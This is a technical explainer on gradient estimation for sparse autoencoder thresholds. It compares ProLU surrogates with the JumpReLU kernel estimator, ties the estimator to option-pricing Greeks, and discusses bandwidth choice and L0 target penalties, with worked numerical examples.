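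Taggart could have used any pseudo-derivative for D, and even with D fixed, the scale of the surrogate is arbitrary. H is always 0 or 1, so H² is the same function as H, and ProLU could also be written as ReLU(m) · H(m + b)². The chain rule then gives 2m for b and 1 + 2m for m. Higher powers give larger multiples of m. Taggart concluded that the formula should perhaps include an adjustable constant k, with km for b and 1 + km for m. The Adam optimiser, which Taggart used, divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its size, so k would make little difference to b. But k would matter for the encoder row, because a larger k gives strong activations more weight relative to weak ones.

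### What pushes the bias up or down

Suppose that a latent's correct output on some input is c, and that its loss is (f − c)² + λf, where f is its actual output and λ = 0.1. On an active sample f = m, and the error signal that reaches the latent is

s = 2(m − c) + λ

ProLU-ReLU uses s as the gradient for the bias b, and ProLU-STE uses s · m. Gradient descent moves b in the direction opposite to the total gradient, so a positive total lowers b and raises the threshold.

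For example, with b = −0.5, a batch might have three active samples. One is a false alarm, where interference gives m = 0.6 although the concept is absent. In the other two, the concept is present but the output is slightly too small.

| Sample | m | c | s | ProLU-ReLU signal to b | ProLU-STE signal to b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Real case | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
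| Real case | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | | 0.7 | −0.42 |

The threshold should rise past 0.6. That would remove the false alarm, which adds 0.42 to the loss (0.36 in error and 0.06 in penalty), without changing the real cases. ProLU-ReLU raises the threshold. ProLU-STE lowers it, because the real cases' outputs are too small and these cases outweigh the false alarm. But lowering the threshold doesn't increase those outputs, which stay at 2.0 as long as the threshold is below 2.0. With five real cases instead of two, ProLU-ReLU would also lower the threshold.

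Training can partly repair this, because the same error signals also lengthen the encoder row, which makes the real outputs grow towards 2.2. Once the outputs reach 2.15, which is λ/2 below the correct value, s is zero for the real cases and they stop affecting b. Only the false alarm still affects b, and under both rules it raises the threshold. So the surrogate becomes more useful as the encoder learns the right output sizes, at least in a case this simple.

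If the threshold rises too far, though, the correction is weaker. A real case that falls below the threshold becomes inactive and drops out of the total, so it cannot help lower the threshold. Only the remaining active samples can do that, and only if their outputs are too small. A latent that has stopped firing altogether gets no signal from either rule.

The penalty adds λ to s on every active sample, which steadily pushes b down. This is consistent with the learned biases being mostly negative. Taggart expected their exact distribution to depend on the penalty coefficient. The surrogates can also move positive biases below zero, where they start to affect the output. Taggart also tried a hybrid that used ProLU for negative biases and ReLU for positive ones. It made no notable difference, which is unsurprising if few biases were positive, and Taggart kept the simpler function.

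### The experiments

Taggart trained SAEs on the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 16, or 16 latents per dimension of the activation vector. That comes to 12,288 latents for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. Each run took roughly 100,000 gradient steps on about 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset.

Taggart resampled dead latents at steps 25,000 and 50,000, using Anthropic's procedure for restarting them with new encoder rows. Resampling matters for ProLU because neither surrogate can revive a dead latent. After each resampling, the learning rate warmed up again over 2,000 steps. Starting at step 75,000, it fell to a tenth of its initial value over 20,000 steps.

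Taggart trained the autoencoders in three sweeps of 30, 48 and 30 runs. Each sweep varied the activation function (ReLU, ProLU-ReLU or ProLU-STE), the kind of sparsity penalty and the penalty's coefficient. The first two sweeps restarted dead latents with encoder rows at 0.02 times the average length, and the third used 0.2. The third also used different coefficient ranges for different functions, because the same coefficient had produced very different levels of sparsity depending on the function. In the earlier sweeps, the functions' sparsity ranges had therefore overlapped too little for a fair comparison.

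Taggart compared the SAEs under two penalties, L1 and the sum of the square roots of the latents' outputs, which others had already found to improve ordinary SAEs. Four latents with outputs of 1 and two latents with outputs of 2 both have an L1 penalty of 4, although the second code is twice as sparse. The square-root penalty is 4 for the four latents and about 2.8 for the two, so it favours the sparser code. It approximates the number of active latents better than L1 does, and it still has a gradient. Including it made the test harder, because ProLU had to beat a ReLU SAE trained with this better penalty as well as one trained with L1.

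Taggart measured quality by degradation, the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. ProLU was a Pareto improvement over ReLU SAEs in degradation and L0 with either penalty. The best combination of activation function and penalty used L1 below an L0 of 25 and the square-root penalty above it. However, one of the activation functions had no L1 runs above 25, so that combination might have done better there.

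This evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and it concerns reconstruction and sparsity, not whether people could interpret the latents. When recommending a grant on Manifund, a site for funding research projects, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda listed ProLU among several new ideas for training SAEs that had "wildly varying amounts of rigour behind them" and that few people had tried to replicate. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did later find that ProLU outperformed ReLU.

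### Did scale consistency cause the improvement?

Taggart designed ProLU to keep sizes in proportion, but did not take the improvement as proof that this caused it. *ProLU* argues that the surrogates would be expected to minimise the loss less well than true gradients do, because they are not gradients of the loss. If the SAEs are better anyway, the loss may have been the wrong thing to minimise.

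Researchers want an SAE with a small L0 that does little damage to the language model's predictions. However, training minimises squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, or the square-root version of that penalty. An SAE can therefore get worse on the training loss while getting better at what researchers want. In Taggart's words, the invented gradients may have "happened to point more in the direction of what we actually want".

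In ProLU-ReLU, the L1 penalty contributes λ to a bias's surrogate gradient for each sample on which the latent fires. Over a batch, this adds up to λ times the number of such samples, and summing these counts over all latents gives the batch's total L0. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on the thresholds of the latents that fire most often. Raising a threshold switches off weak activations without shrinking strong ones, whereas the same push on b in an ordinary ReLU SAE shrinks every output. The surrogate thus turns part of the L1 penalty into pressure on L0, although the rest still reaches the encoder row and shrinks the outputs.

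Before looking at the data, Taggart predicted that if slack explained the gains, ProLU SAEs would do no better than ReLU SAEs, and possibly worse, when judged by the training objective, squared error against L1. Taggart also thought the better SAEs might have larger active latents on average, as measured by the ratio of L1 to L0.

The prediction about the training objective largely held. Plain ReLU SAEs lay along the whole frontier of squared error against L1. Other combinations also reached it in places, including ProLU-STE at the less sparse end. Taggart concluded that ProLU had probably not improved on the training objective, but that the results did not show that doing worse on that objective caused its gains on the real goal.

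But scale consistency predicts the same frontier. Suppose a concept has size 2 and the threshold is 0.5. A ReLU outputs 1.5, with a squared error of 0.25 and an L1 of 1.5. ProLU outputs 2, with no error and an L1 of 2. Both use one latent, so ProLU is better on error and L0. Neither is better on both error and L1, because ProLU's accurate output has a higher L1. ReLU would therefore stay on the frontier of error and L1 even if ProLU's thresholds had been set by hand, without a surrogate.

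The plot of L1 against L0 was not decisive either. Taggart thought it suggested that ProLU's latents shrank less, which could explain the gains. But less shrinkage also fits scale consistency. A ReLU SAE that keeps its biases near zero to preserve activation sizes will let more interference through, and then needs another way to keep its outputs down. Taggart also had not recorded the square-root penalty during training, so no one could judge the runs trained on it by their own objective.

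Comparing the three activation functions does not separate the explanations either. ProLU-ReLU and ProLU-STE compute the same function, so differences between them must come from the surrogate, but neither has a true gradient for its bias. ReLU and ProLU-ReLU share a backward rule, but that rule is a true gradient for ReLU and a surrogate for ProLU-ReLU. A cleaner test would train ProLU with frozen thresholds, for instance ones copied from a trained SAE. This would keep scale consistency and remove the need for a surrogate. If most of the improvement remained, that part would be due to the shape of the function.

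In the discussion under the post, Taggart guessed that the ProLU-STE gradients, combined with an L1 penalty, point more towards a low L0, and doubted that similar gradients would help an ordinary ReLU. If that is right, some of ProLU's advantage should disappear once the training loss penalises L0 directly, because there would be less of a mismatch between the loss and L0 for a wrong gradient to make up for.

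## When does a surrogate estimate a true gradient?

A surrogate estimates the true gradient of the expected loss when its pseudo-derivative is a narrow bump centred on the threshold, with an area equal to the size of the jump. The expected loss is the loss averaged over all the activations the language model produces. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed this result for JumpReLU SAEs in July 2024. It does not cover ProLU's surrogates, which are not bumps of this kind.

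### The slope of the expected loss

Take one latent with pre-activation z, threshold θ and a decoder direction d of length one. Let r be the part of the input that the decoder bias and the other active latents leave unexplained, and let c = d·r be its component along d. The ideal output for the latent is c. The squared error is ‖r‖² with the latent off and ‖r‖² − 2cz + z² with it on. An L0 penalty adds λ when it is on, so switching the latent on changes the loss by

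G = z² − 2cz + λ

The sample's loss is therefore G · H(z − θ) plus terms that do not depend on θ. To average this over the data, let p(t) be the density of pre-activations at t, and let E[G | z = t] be the average of G among samples whose pre-activation is t. Then

E[G · H(z − θ)] = ∫ E[G | z = t] p(t) dt, from t = θ upwards

The step function has disappeared, and θ is now only the lower limit of an integral. Raising θ slightly removes a thin slice at t = θ, so the derivative is minus the value of the integrand there:

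−E[G | z = θ] · p(θ) = (E[2cθ − θ² | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the same result as

dE[L]/dθ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ), where I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

The two agree if we set H(0) = ½. A latent exactly at the threshold then contributes θ/2 to the reconstruction, so d·(x − x̂) = c − θ/2 and I = 2cθ − θ².

E[I | z = θ] is the average rise in squared error when a borderline sample is switched off. It is negative if the latent increases the error there, which happens when θ is more than twice the ideal output. λ is the penalty removed by switching the sample off. The density p(θ) measures how many samples are borderline, and so scales the effect of a small change in the threshold. If the bracket is negative, raising the threshold lowers the expected loss. The slope is zero when the average rise in error equals λ.

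The formula reproduces the first section's example of evenly spread pre-activations, where λ was 0.3. In that example, c = z, so I = θ² at the threshold, and the density is 1. The slope is therefore θ² − 0.3, which gives the same −0.05 at θ = 0.5 and the same optimum of 0.548.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

During training the density is unknown, but samples can be used to estimate it. The standard technique is kernel density estimation. In its simplest form, one counts the samples within a window of width ε and divides by Nε, where N is the total number of samples. If 12 of 1,000 samples fall in a window of width 0.1, the estimated density is 0.12. The general form replaces the window with a kernel K, a bump centred on zero with an area of 1:

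p̂(θ) = (1/Nε) Σ K((zₙ − θ)/ε)

The rectangular kernel, which equals 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, gives back the simple count. The slope of the expected loss is a density multiplied by an average, and weighting each sample by I − λ estimates the product in one step:

(1/Nε) Σ (Iₙ − λ) K((zₙ − θ)/ε)

No one has to program this sum separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues assign these pseudo-derivatives, with the asterisk again marking a surrogate:

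∂*JumpReLU(z)/∂θ = −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

∂*H(z − θ)/∂θ = −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

The first pseudo-derivative applies to the reconstruction and the second to the L0 penalty. The true derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's output is −2d·(x − x̂), which is −I/θ. Multiplying it by the first pseudo-derivative cancels the θ and gives I·K/ε. Adding the penalty's contribution, −λK/ε, gives (I − λ)K/ε for each sample, and the batch average matches the kernel estimator above term by term. Yin and colleagues had already used the expected loss to analyse straight-through estimators, but had not made the link to density estimation.

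The sizes of the jumps at the threshold now set the scale of the surrogate, which was arbitrary for Taggart. JumpReLU's output jumps by θ and the gate jumps by 1, so the areas under their two bumps are θ and 1, respectively.

### A batch of four

Let θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, so that I is simply d·(x − x̂). The batch contains four samples:

| Pre-activation z | Ideal output c | Actual output | I | I − λ |
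| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.46 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.53 | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With a bandwidth of 0.2, the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and contains the middle two samples. The estimate is (0 − 0.53)/(4 × 0.2) = −0.66, so gradient descent raises the threshold. This is the right direction because the sample at 0.53 has an ideal output of 0.1, and switching it off lowers its loss from 0.285 to 0.01.

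With a bandwidth of 0.05, the window runs from 0.475 to 0.525. It catches no sample, and the estimate is zero.

With a bandwidth of 4, the window includes all four samples, and the estimate is −0.43/(4 × 4) = −0.03. Its magnitude drops partly because ε is larger, but the distant samples also change the sum. The sample at 2.0, whose output is too small, pushes the threshold down, and three more like it would make the estimate positive. ProLU-STE already has the wrong sign on this batch. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, its signals to the bias are 0.51 from the sample at 0.53 and −1.0 from the sample at 2.0, so it lowers the threshold.

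We can check the estimate at bandwidth 0.2 by moving the threshold. The average loss of the batch is 0.124 lower at θ = 0.6 than at θ = 0.4, a slope of −0.62. The surrogate's estimate of −0.66 is close, but the samples contribute to it differently. In the direct calculation, the samples at 0.46 and 0.53 account for similar shares of the slope, since the latent should be off for both. The surrogate's estimate comes entirely from the sample at 0.53, because I depends on whether the latent is currently on. These errors roughly cancel when equal numbers of samples lie just below and just above the threshold, but they add noise when the window contains only one sample.

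### The same problem in option pricing

Financial mathematicians had met this problem years earlier. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on the future price of an asset, and they estimate its value by averaging the discounted payoff over many simulated price paths. Traders also need the Greeks, which are the sensitivities of that value to inputs such as today's price. Some payoffs jump, such as that of a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. Differentiating this payoff path by path gives zero, as it does for a gate.

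Liu and Hong (2011), in *Kernel Estimation of the Greeks for Options with Discontinuous Payoffs*, considered payoffs that equal g when some quantity h is at least zero and nothing otherwise. They proved that the sensitivity of the average payoff to a parameter a is

E[∂g/∂a, counted only where h ≥ 0] + f(0) · E[g · ∂h/∂a | h = 0]

where f is the density of h. The first term is the ordinary derivative along each path. The second is the contribution of the jump. Setting g = G, h = z − θ and a = θ turns this into the JumpReLU formula, because G does not depend on θ and h falls one for one as θ rises. Their estimator for the second term is also a kernel-weighted average, and with a rectangular kernel it is a finite difference taken across the boundary.

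One test of the kernel method used a digital option that depends on the average price over 50 dates. With 1,000 simulated paths, the method's typical error in the sensitivity to today's price was 4.8%, compared with 24.7% for the likelihood-ratio method, the financial counterpart of REINFORCE. With 100,000 paths, the errors were 1.1% and 2.3%. The kernel method was more accurate both times, but its error fell more slowly as paths were added, because reducing its bias requires a narrower window, which uses fewer paths.

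*Kernel estimation of Greek weights by parameter randomization* (2007) had already used kernels in a different way. It drew the parameter at random and used kernels to estimate the score function, which the likelihood-ratio method requires. For discontinuous payoffs, this estimator converges faster than ordinary finite differences.

The bias can be avoided altogether when the density is known. *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* (Lakshtanov, 2026) does this for price simulations driven by normally distributed random numbers. For each simulated path, the method searches for the nearby point where the payoff jumps, runs the pricing code just before and just after it to measure the jump, and multiplies the jump by the normal density at that point. One test used a contract that becomes worthless if the price falls to 80, with the price at 80.1 and about four days left. Ordinary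 differentiation gave a sensitivity of 0.35, while the corrected method gave 3.24, close to the 3.26 found by repricing the contract at slightly different prices.

This method can't be applied directly to an SAE, because the SAE computes its pre-activations from a language model's activations. The density of these pre-activations has no known formula and changes as the encoder learns. It has to be estimated from samples, which again requires choosing a bandwidth.

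### How wide should the window be?

A wide window biases the estimate because it includes samples unlike the borderline ones, while a narrow window makes the estimate noisy. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report both problems in *Gemma Scope*. The SAEs were sparse enough but reconstructed less well than they could have when the window width ε was too large, and they did not become sparse when ε was too small, because the thresholds failed to train. The L0 penalty in this method acts only through the thresholds, so nothing else can make the SAEs sparse if the thresholds don't change.

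The evenly spread example shows how a wide window can produce excess sparsity. At θ = 0.5, a bandwidth of 0.2 gives an average estimate of −0.075 instead of −0.05. The threshold then settles at 0.573, above the optimum of 0.548, whereas with a bandwidth of 0.02 it settles at 0.550. The direction of the bias depends on the shape of the density, so it may not be upward for every latent.

The noise depends on how many samples fall in the window, which is about N · ε · p(θ) for a batch of N samples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and ε = 0.001, so about 4.1 · p(θ) samples fall in the window. They scaled the activations to a mean squared norm of 1, so pre-activations are small and densities can be well above 1.

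For illustration, suppose the activations have 3,600 dimensions, roughly as in Gemma 2 9B, and a latent's pre-activations are as spread out as those of a random direction. Their standard deviation is then 1/60, or about 0.017. If they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, these are the expected numbers of samples in the window:

| Threshold | Standard deviations from zero | Density | Samples per batch |
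| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (the starting value) | 0.06 | 24 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 0.067 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

At the last threshold, only about one batch in thirty gives the threshold any signal. The length of training limits the damage. Over 8 billion tokens, or nearly two million batches, even this threshold would receive about 64,000 samples. Each step is small, so independent noise largely averages out over many steps. Adam also compensates for rare signals by rescaling gradients. When a threshold that gets a signal in one batch out of a hundred does get one, it moves about ten times as far as a threshold that gets a signal in every batch.

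Liu and Hong give a rule for choosing the bandwidth. In their problem, the bias grows as ε² and the noise shrinks as 1/√(nε), where n is the number of samples, so the best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/5) and the error falls as n^(−2/5). This rule does not quite fit the JumpReLU estimator. Because I jumps at the threshold, the bias generally grows as ε, and balancing it against the noise gives a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/3). Both rules assume a single estimate from a fixed sample. Training uses many batches, which average away noise but not bias, so it calls for a narrower window than either rule gives for one batch.

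In practice, researchers have chosen ε by trial and error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked across models and layers, though they suspected that the literature on density estimation contained a more principled way to choose it. Liu and Hong, for instance, set their bandwidth from a small pilot simulation. Lieberum and colleagues settled on 0.001 after their own sweeps, and McDougall and colleagues kept it for Gemma 3. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses 0.001 for its Qwen3 SAEs, with batches five times as large.

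The bandwidth ε is a distance on the scale of the pre-activations, and other recipes scale their data differently, so their values can't be compared directly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, sets ε to 1.0, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) sets it to 2, which are nominally a thousand times larger. A fairer comparison divides ε by the spread of pre-activations along a random direction of length one. That spread is about the typical norm of the activations divided by the square root of their dimension.

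| Recipe | Typical norm | ε | Spread along a random direction | ε divided by the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.017 (3,600 dimensions) | 0.06 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 28 | 1.0 | 1.0 (768 dimensions) | 1 |
| Anthropic | √n, for n dimensions | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The gap shrinks from a factor of 2,000 to about 33. Training length may explain part of what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 200 million samples, a fortieth of the data used in the JumpReLU paper, so far fewer samples would fall in a narrow window around each threshold. The last row of the table is only a rough guide because Anthropic's encoder rows and decoder columns can have any length. Anthropic's surrogate also trains the encoder, so its window affects more than the threshold.

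The shape of the kernel matters less than its width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the rectangle with triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabola-shaped) kernels on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and found nearly the same curves of reconstruction against sparsity. Liu and Hong had recommended a smooth kernel as more robust, and the difference shows clearly on a very small batch. In the batch of four, a Gaussian kernel with ε = 0.05 gives −0.88, whereas the rectangle gave zero, because the Gaussian's tails reach the samples at 0.46 and 0.53.

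### From the formula to the code

A threshold has to stay positive, so the training code stores its logarithm, t, and computes θ = exp(t). Each update to t therefore multiplies θ by a factor. The thresholds start at 0.001, and reaching 0.05 means raising t by 3.9. If Adam moves t by about the learning rate, 0.00007, at each step, this takes roughly 56,000 steps in a consistent direction, or about 3% of the training run.

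The window can still extend below zero if θ falls under ε/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply a ReLU to the pre-activations before the gate, to keep negative ones from influencing the threshold's gradient. This doesn't change the forward pass, since those latents were off anyway. In the published pseudocode, however, all negative pre-activations affect the gradient when θ is below ε/2, because the ReLU sets them to 0, which lies inside the window. The thresholds start at ε, so the problem arises only if one falls by more than half.

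The pseudocode also differs from the equations in computing L0 from the latents' outputs instead of their pre-activations. A sample just below the threshold has an output of 0, which normally lies outside the window, so the penalty acts only on samples just above the threshold. This roughly halves the effective λ. The difference matters little when researchers try a range of λ values and compare the resulting SAEs by their measured L0, but someone who reuses a published λ with code that follows the equations would get a sparser SAE.

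### Training towards a chosen L0

With a fixed λ, the final L0 is known only after training. The same pseudo-derivatives work for other losses built from step functions, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to aim for a target T with the penalty

λ(L0/T − 1)²

Each additional active latent now adds about (2λ/T)(L0/T − 1) to the penalty instead of a constant. With T = 50 and λ = 1, one more latent raises the penalty by about 0.008 for an input with 60 active latents and lowers it by about 0.008 for an input with 40. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those trained with the ordinary penalty. As written, the formula squares the deviation for each input separately, so it also discourages variation in L0 between inputs, although allowing that variation is one advantage of a threshold.

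McDougall and colleagues use a similar quadratic penalty, λ(2/T)(L0 − T)². They say the factor 2/T makes the gradient roughly match that of the ordinary penalty when L0 is twice the target. However, the derivative of the printed formula with respect to L0 is 4λ at that point, and a factor of 1/(2T) would give λ, matching the ordinary penalty. They also penalize latents that fire too often. A latent's firing frequency is the average of its gate over the batch, so the same kernel estimate supplies the gradient.

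SAEs trained with a target number of active latents in the loss can still miss it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs with the target loss, set to 256, while adding random noise to the pre-activations before the gate. The SAEs ended with 122 and 203 active latents at the two highest noise levels, and overshot the target by 30% at another level. The paper attributes the shortfall to noise pushing pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the loss could lower the thresholds.

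Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the ordinary penalty and adjust λ during training. After each batch, a controller compares a running average of L0 with the target and raises or lowers λ by at most 0.03%. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the controller makes the adjustments a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting. At any given step, the penalty uses the same λ for every latent on every input, so L0 can still differ between inputs.

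### What the estimate leaves out

A threshold gets no signal when no pre-activations fall inside its window. Sometimes this happens by chance in a small batch, and a wider window or more data would help. But if a latent's pre-activations never come near its threshold, p(θ) is zero and so is the true gradient. In the evenly spread example, any threshold above 1 keeps the latent off for every input. The expected loss is 0.333 for all such thresholds, compared with 0.190 at the optimum, so a better gradient estimate cannot reactivate the latent. It needs some other signal, such as the small extra penalty that Anthropic applies to inactive latents.

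The result also applies only to the threshold, with every other parameter held fixed. Suppose a sample has z = 0.505 and θ = 0.5. Shortening the encoder row by 2% moves z to 0.495 and switches the latent off, just as raising the threshold to 0.51 would. This crossing also changes the expected loss, but the JumpReLU paper applies its surrogate only to the threshold. The encoder row receives the ordinary gradient, which accounts for changes in the output of active latents but not for crossings. The combined parameter updates therefore do not estimate the full gradient of the expected loss, even when the threshold component is accurate.

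## Should the surrogate also reach the encoder weights?

A surrogate could also supply the part of the encoder row's gradient that comes from samples crossing the threshold. Three groups have described whether they include this part and why, but their accounts conflict and none gives figures.

### Three conflicting reports

Taggart recalled that ProLU-STE did significantly worse when its surrogate reached the bias b but not the pre-activation m. Taggart was also fairly sure of having tried the reverse, which didn't work well either.

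Rajamanoharan and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. Their published code gives the pre-activation its ordinary derivative, with the comment "We don't apply STE to x input". They wrote online that they had tried adding pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters, but this worked less well than using them only for the threshold.

Anthropic said in January 2025 that it lets the gradient flow through the straight-through estimator "to all model parameters, not just the JumpReLU thresholds". It offered its recipe as a starting point for other groups and had not extensively tested the individual choices.

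The equations in Anthropic's update don't match that description. They give JumpReLU's derivative with respect to the pre-activation as 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which is the ordinary derivative. A surrogate that reached the encoder would need an extra term, such as

∂*JumpReLU/∂z = H(z − θ) + (θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

With θ = 1 and Anthropic's bandwidth of 2, the window runs from 0 to 2. A sample at z = 0.8 is off, and its derivative is 0 in the printed version and 0.5 with the extra term. At z = 1.5 the derivatives are 1 and 1.5, and at z = 3 both are 1. The code may contain a term that the equations omit, or the encoder may receive only ordinary gradients, in which case the statement about "all model parameters" is misleading. It's unclear from the update which version produced Anthropic's results.

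### What the encoder would gain

The reasoning about the expected loss extends to the encoder row. Let v be the centred input, so that z = w·v + b_enc for a latent with row w, and let G again be the change in loss when the latent switches on. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to w is

E[∂G/∂w · H(z − θ)] + E[G v | z = θ] · p(θ)

The left-hand term is the ordinary gradient from active samples. The right-hand term comes from samples crossing the threshold and mirrors the threshold's gradient, −E[G | z = θ] · p(θ).

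Once the threshold has settled, G averages to zero over borderline inputs. The crossing term then has no component along w, because w·v is the same for all of these inputs, but it can still rotate the row. Some borderline inputs should switch the latent on and others should not. If the two groups differ in direction, the crossing term turns the row towards the inputs that should switch it on. So in principle the encoder could benefit from a surrogate.

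A surrogate on the encoder weights would add noise to their gradient. With a bandwidth of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.05, the extra term is θ/ε = 50 for a sample inside the window, while the ordinary derivative of an active sample is 1. Only about one sample per batch falls in the window at that threshold, so an encoder row would occasionally receive a large extra term on top of a gradient that was already informative. Adam divides by the running size of the gradient, so these large terms would also shrink the updates from the ordinary gradient. With a bandwidth of 2 and a threshold of 1, the extra term is only 0.5. The surrogate might therefore hurt at Rajamanoharan's bandwidth and be harmless at Anthropic's, but no one has published a test of this.

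### Why ProLU's bias may have needed the extra term

None of these groups has explained Taggart's result. The explanation below rests on a new calculation for a single latent, not on an experiment.

Let s be the error signal that reaches the latent on an active sample. With ordinary gradients, the encoder row receives the sum of s · v over the active samples. The dot product of that sum with the row w is the sum of s · (w·v), which equals the sum of s · m, the signal that ProLU-STE sends to b. When the encoder settles, its gradient is zero, so the signal to b is also zero, whatever the value of b. The bias therefore moves only while the row is still changing, and stops at an arbitrary value.

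Under plain gradient descent with small steps and a single learning rate, the bias b changes at the same rate as half the squared length of the encoder row w, so b − ½‖w‖² stays constant. If the row grows from length 1 to 1.1, b rises by 0.105, no matter how many false alarms result. Taggart used Adam, which breaks this exact relation, but the average gradient for b is still zero once the row's average gradient is zero.

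For a numerical check, let b = −0.45 and the L1 coefficient be 0.1. Ten samples contain the concept at size 2 and have m = 1.8. Two others are false alarms with m = 0.5 and a correct output of 0. The threshold should rise past 0.5 to remove them. The error signal is 2(1.8 − 2) + 0.1 = −0.3 for each sample with the concept and 2(0.5) + 0.1 = 1.1 for each false alarm.

| Signal to b at the start | Ten real cases | Two false alarms | Total |
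| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProLU-ReLU (sum of s) | −3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| ProLU-STE (sum of s · m) | −5.4 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Both totals are negative, so both rules raise b and lower the threshold, which is the wrong direction. We then hold b fixed and let the encoder adjust its scale, multiplying every m by the same factor until the updates no longer grow or shrink the row.

| Rule | Scale factor | m, real cases | m, false alarms | Signal to b |
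| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProLU-ReLU | 1.065 | 1.918 | 0.533 | +1.68 |
| ProLU-STE for b alone | 1.065 | 1.918 | 0.533 | 0 |
| ProLU-STE for b and m | 1.074 | 1.933 | 0.537 | +0.60 |

ProLU-ReLU and the full ProLU-STE now raise the threshold, as they should. ProLU-STE for b alone has stopped, with both false alarms still active.

The difference comes from how each rule weights the samples. The ordinary encoder gradient for the row's scale weights each error by m. ProLU-ReLU leaves the errors for b unweighted, so weak activations count for relatively more in b than in the row, and false alarms dominate the update to b. Full ProLU-STE weights errors by m(1 + m) for the row's scale and by m for b, so weak activations again count for relatively more in b. When only b gets the surrogate, errors are weighted by m for both the row's scale and b, so they cancel.

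In a real SAE, the encoder row can also rotate away from the false alarms, other latents change the errors, and training may end before anything settles. Still, the calculation would reconcile Taggart's experience with that of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. A narrow window around the threshold includes the false alarms and excludes the real cases, so its signal doesn't cancel when the encoder settles. JumpReLU's threshold can therefore be trained without a surrogate gradient on the encoder.

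### Where each penalty sends its pressure

The value of an encoder surrogate also depends on what the encoder already receives from the sparsity penalty. An L1 penalty reaches the encoder through ordinary derivatives, while an L0 penalty acts only on parameters that have a surrogate. Anthropic uses a penalty between the two:

λ Σ tanh(4 · f · ‖d‖)

Here f is a latent's output and ‖d‖ is the length of its decoder column, which Anthropic lets vary. The product f‖d‖ is the latent's effective size, meaning the length of what it adds to the reconstruction. These are the penalties per latent, with λ = 1:

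| Effective size | L1 | L1 slope | L0 | L0 slope | tanh | tanh slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000002 |

A latent of size 0.5 or more adds almost a full unit to the tanh penalty, much as it would to L0, and the penalty barely shrinks strong outputs. It shrinks weak ones more than L1 does, and its gradient reaches the encoder without a surrogate.

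Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't consider it a defect that the L0 penalty puts no pressure on the encoder. The encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct, and the thresholds control sparsity. The researchers compare this with TopK SAEs, which enforce sparsity by keeping a fixed number of the largest pre-activations. When they replaced L0 with an L1 penalty, which puts pressure on the encoder even for strong outputs, reconstruction was worse at a given sparsity, so pressure on the encoder is not helpful in itself.

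Training can start slowly when the sparsity penalty updates only the thresholds, as in the original recipe. If pre-activations are spread like those of a random direction, the initial threshold of 0.001 leaves about 48% of latents on, or about 62,000 per input in an SAE with 131,072 latents. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by a researcher who had used both recipes, reports that with the original recipe, L0 barely fell and seemed not to respond to the penalty coefficient until after about a billion tokens. The researcher never got that recipe to work in a toy model. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to the coefficient as it does in an ordinary L1 SAE, and training needed far fewer tokens.

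The toy results come from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. After 15 million samples, L0 ended near 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. The paper follows Anthropic's setup but defines a pseudo-derivative only for the threshold. If its code does the same, these results did not depend on a surrogate gradient for the encoder.

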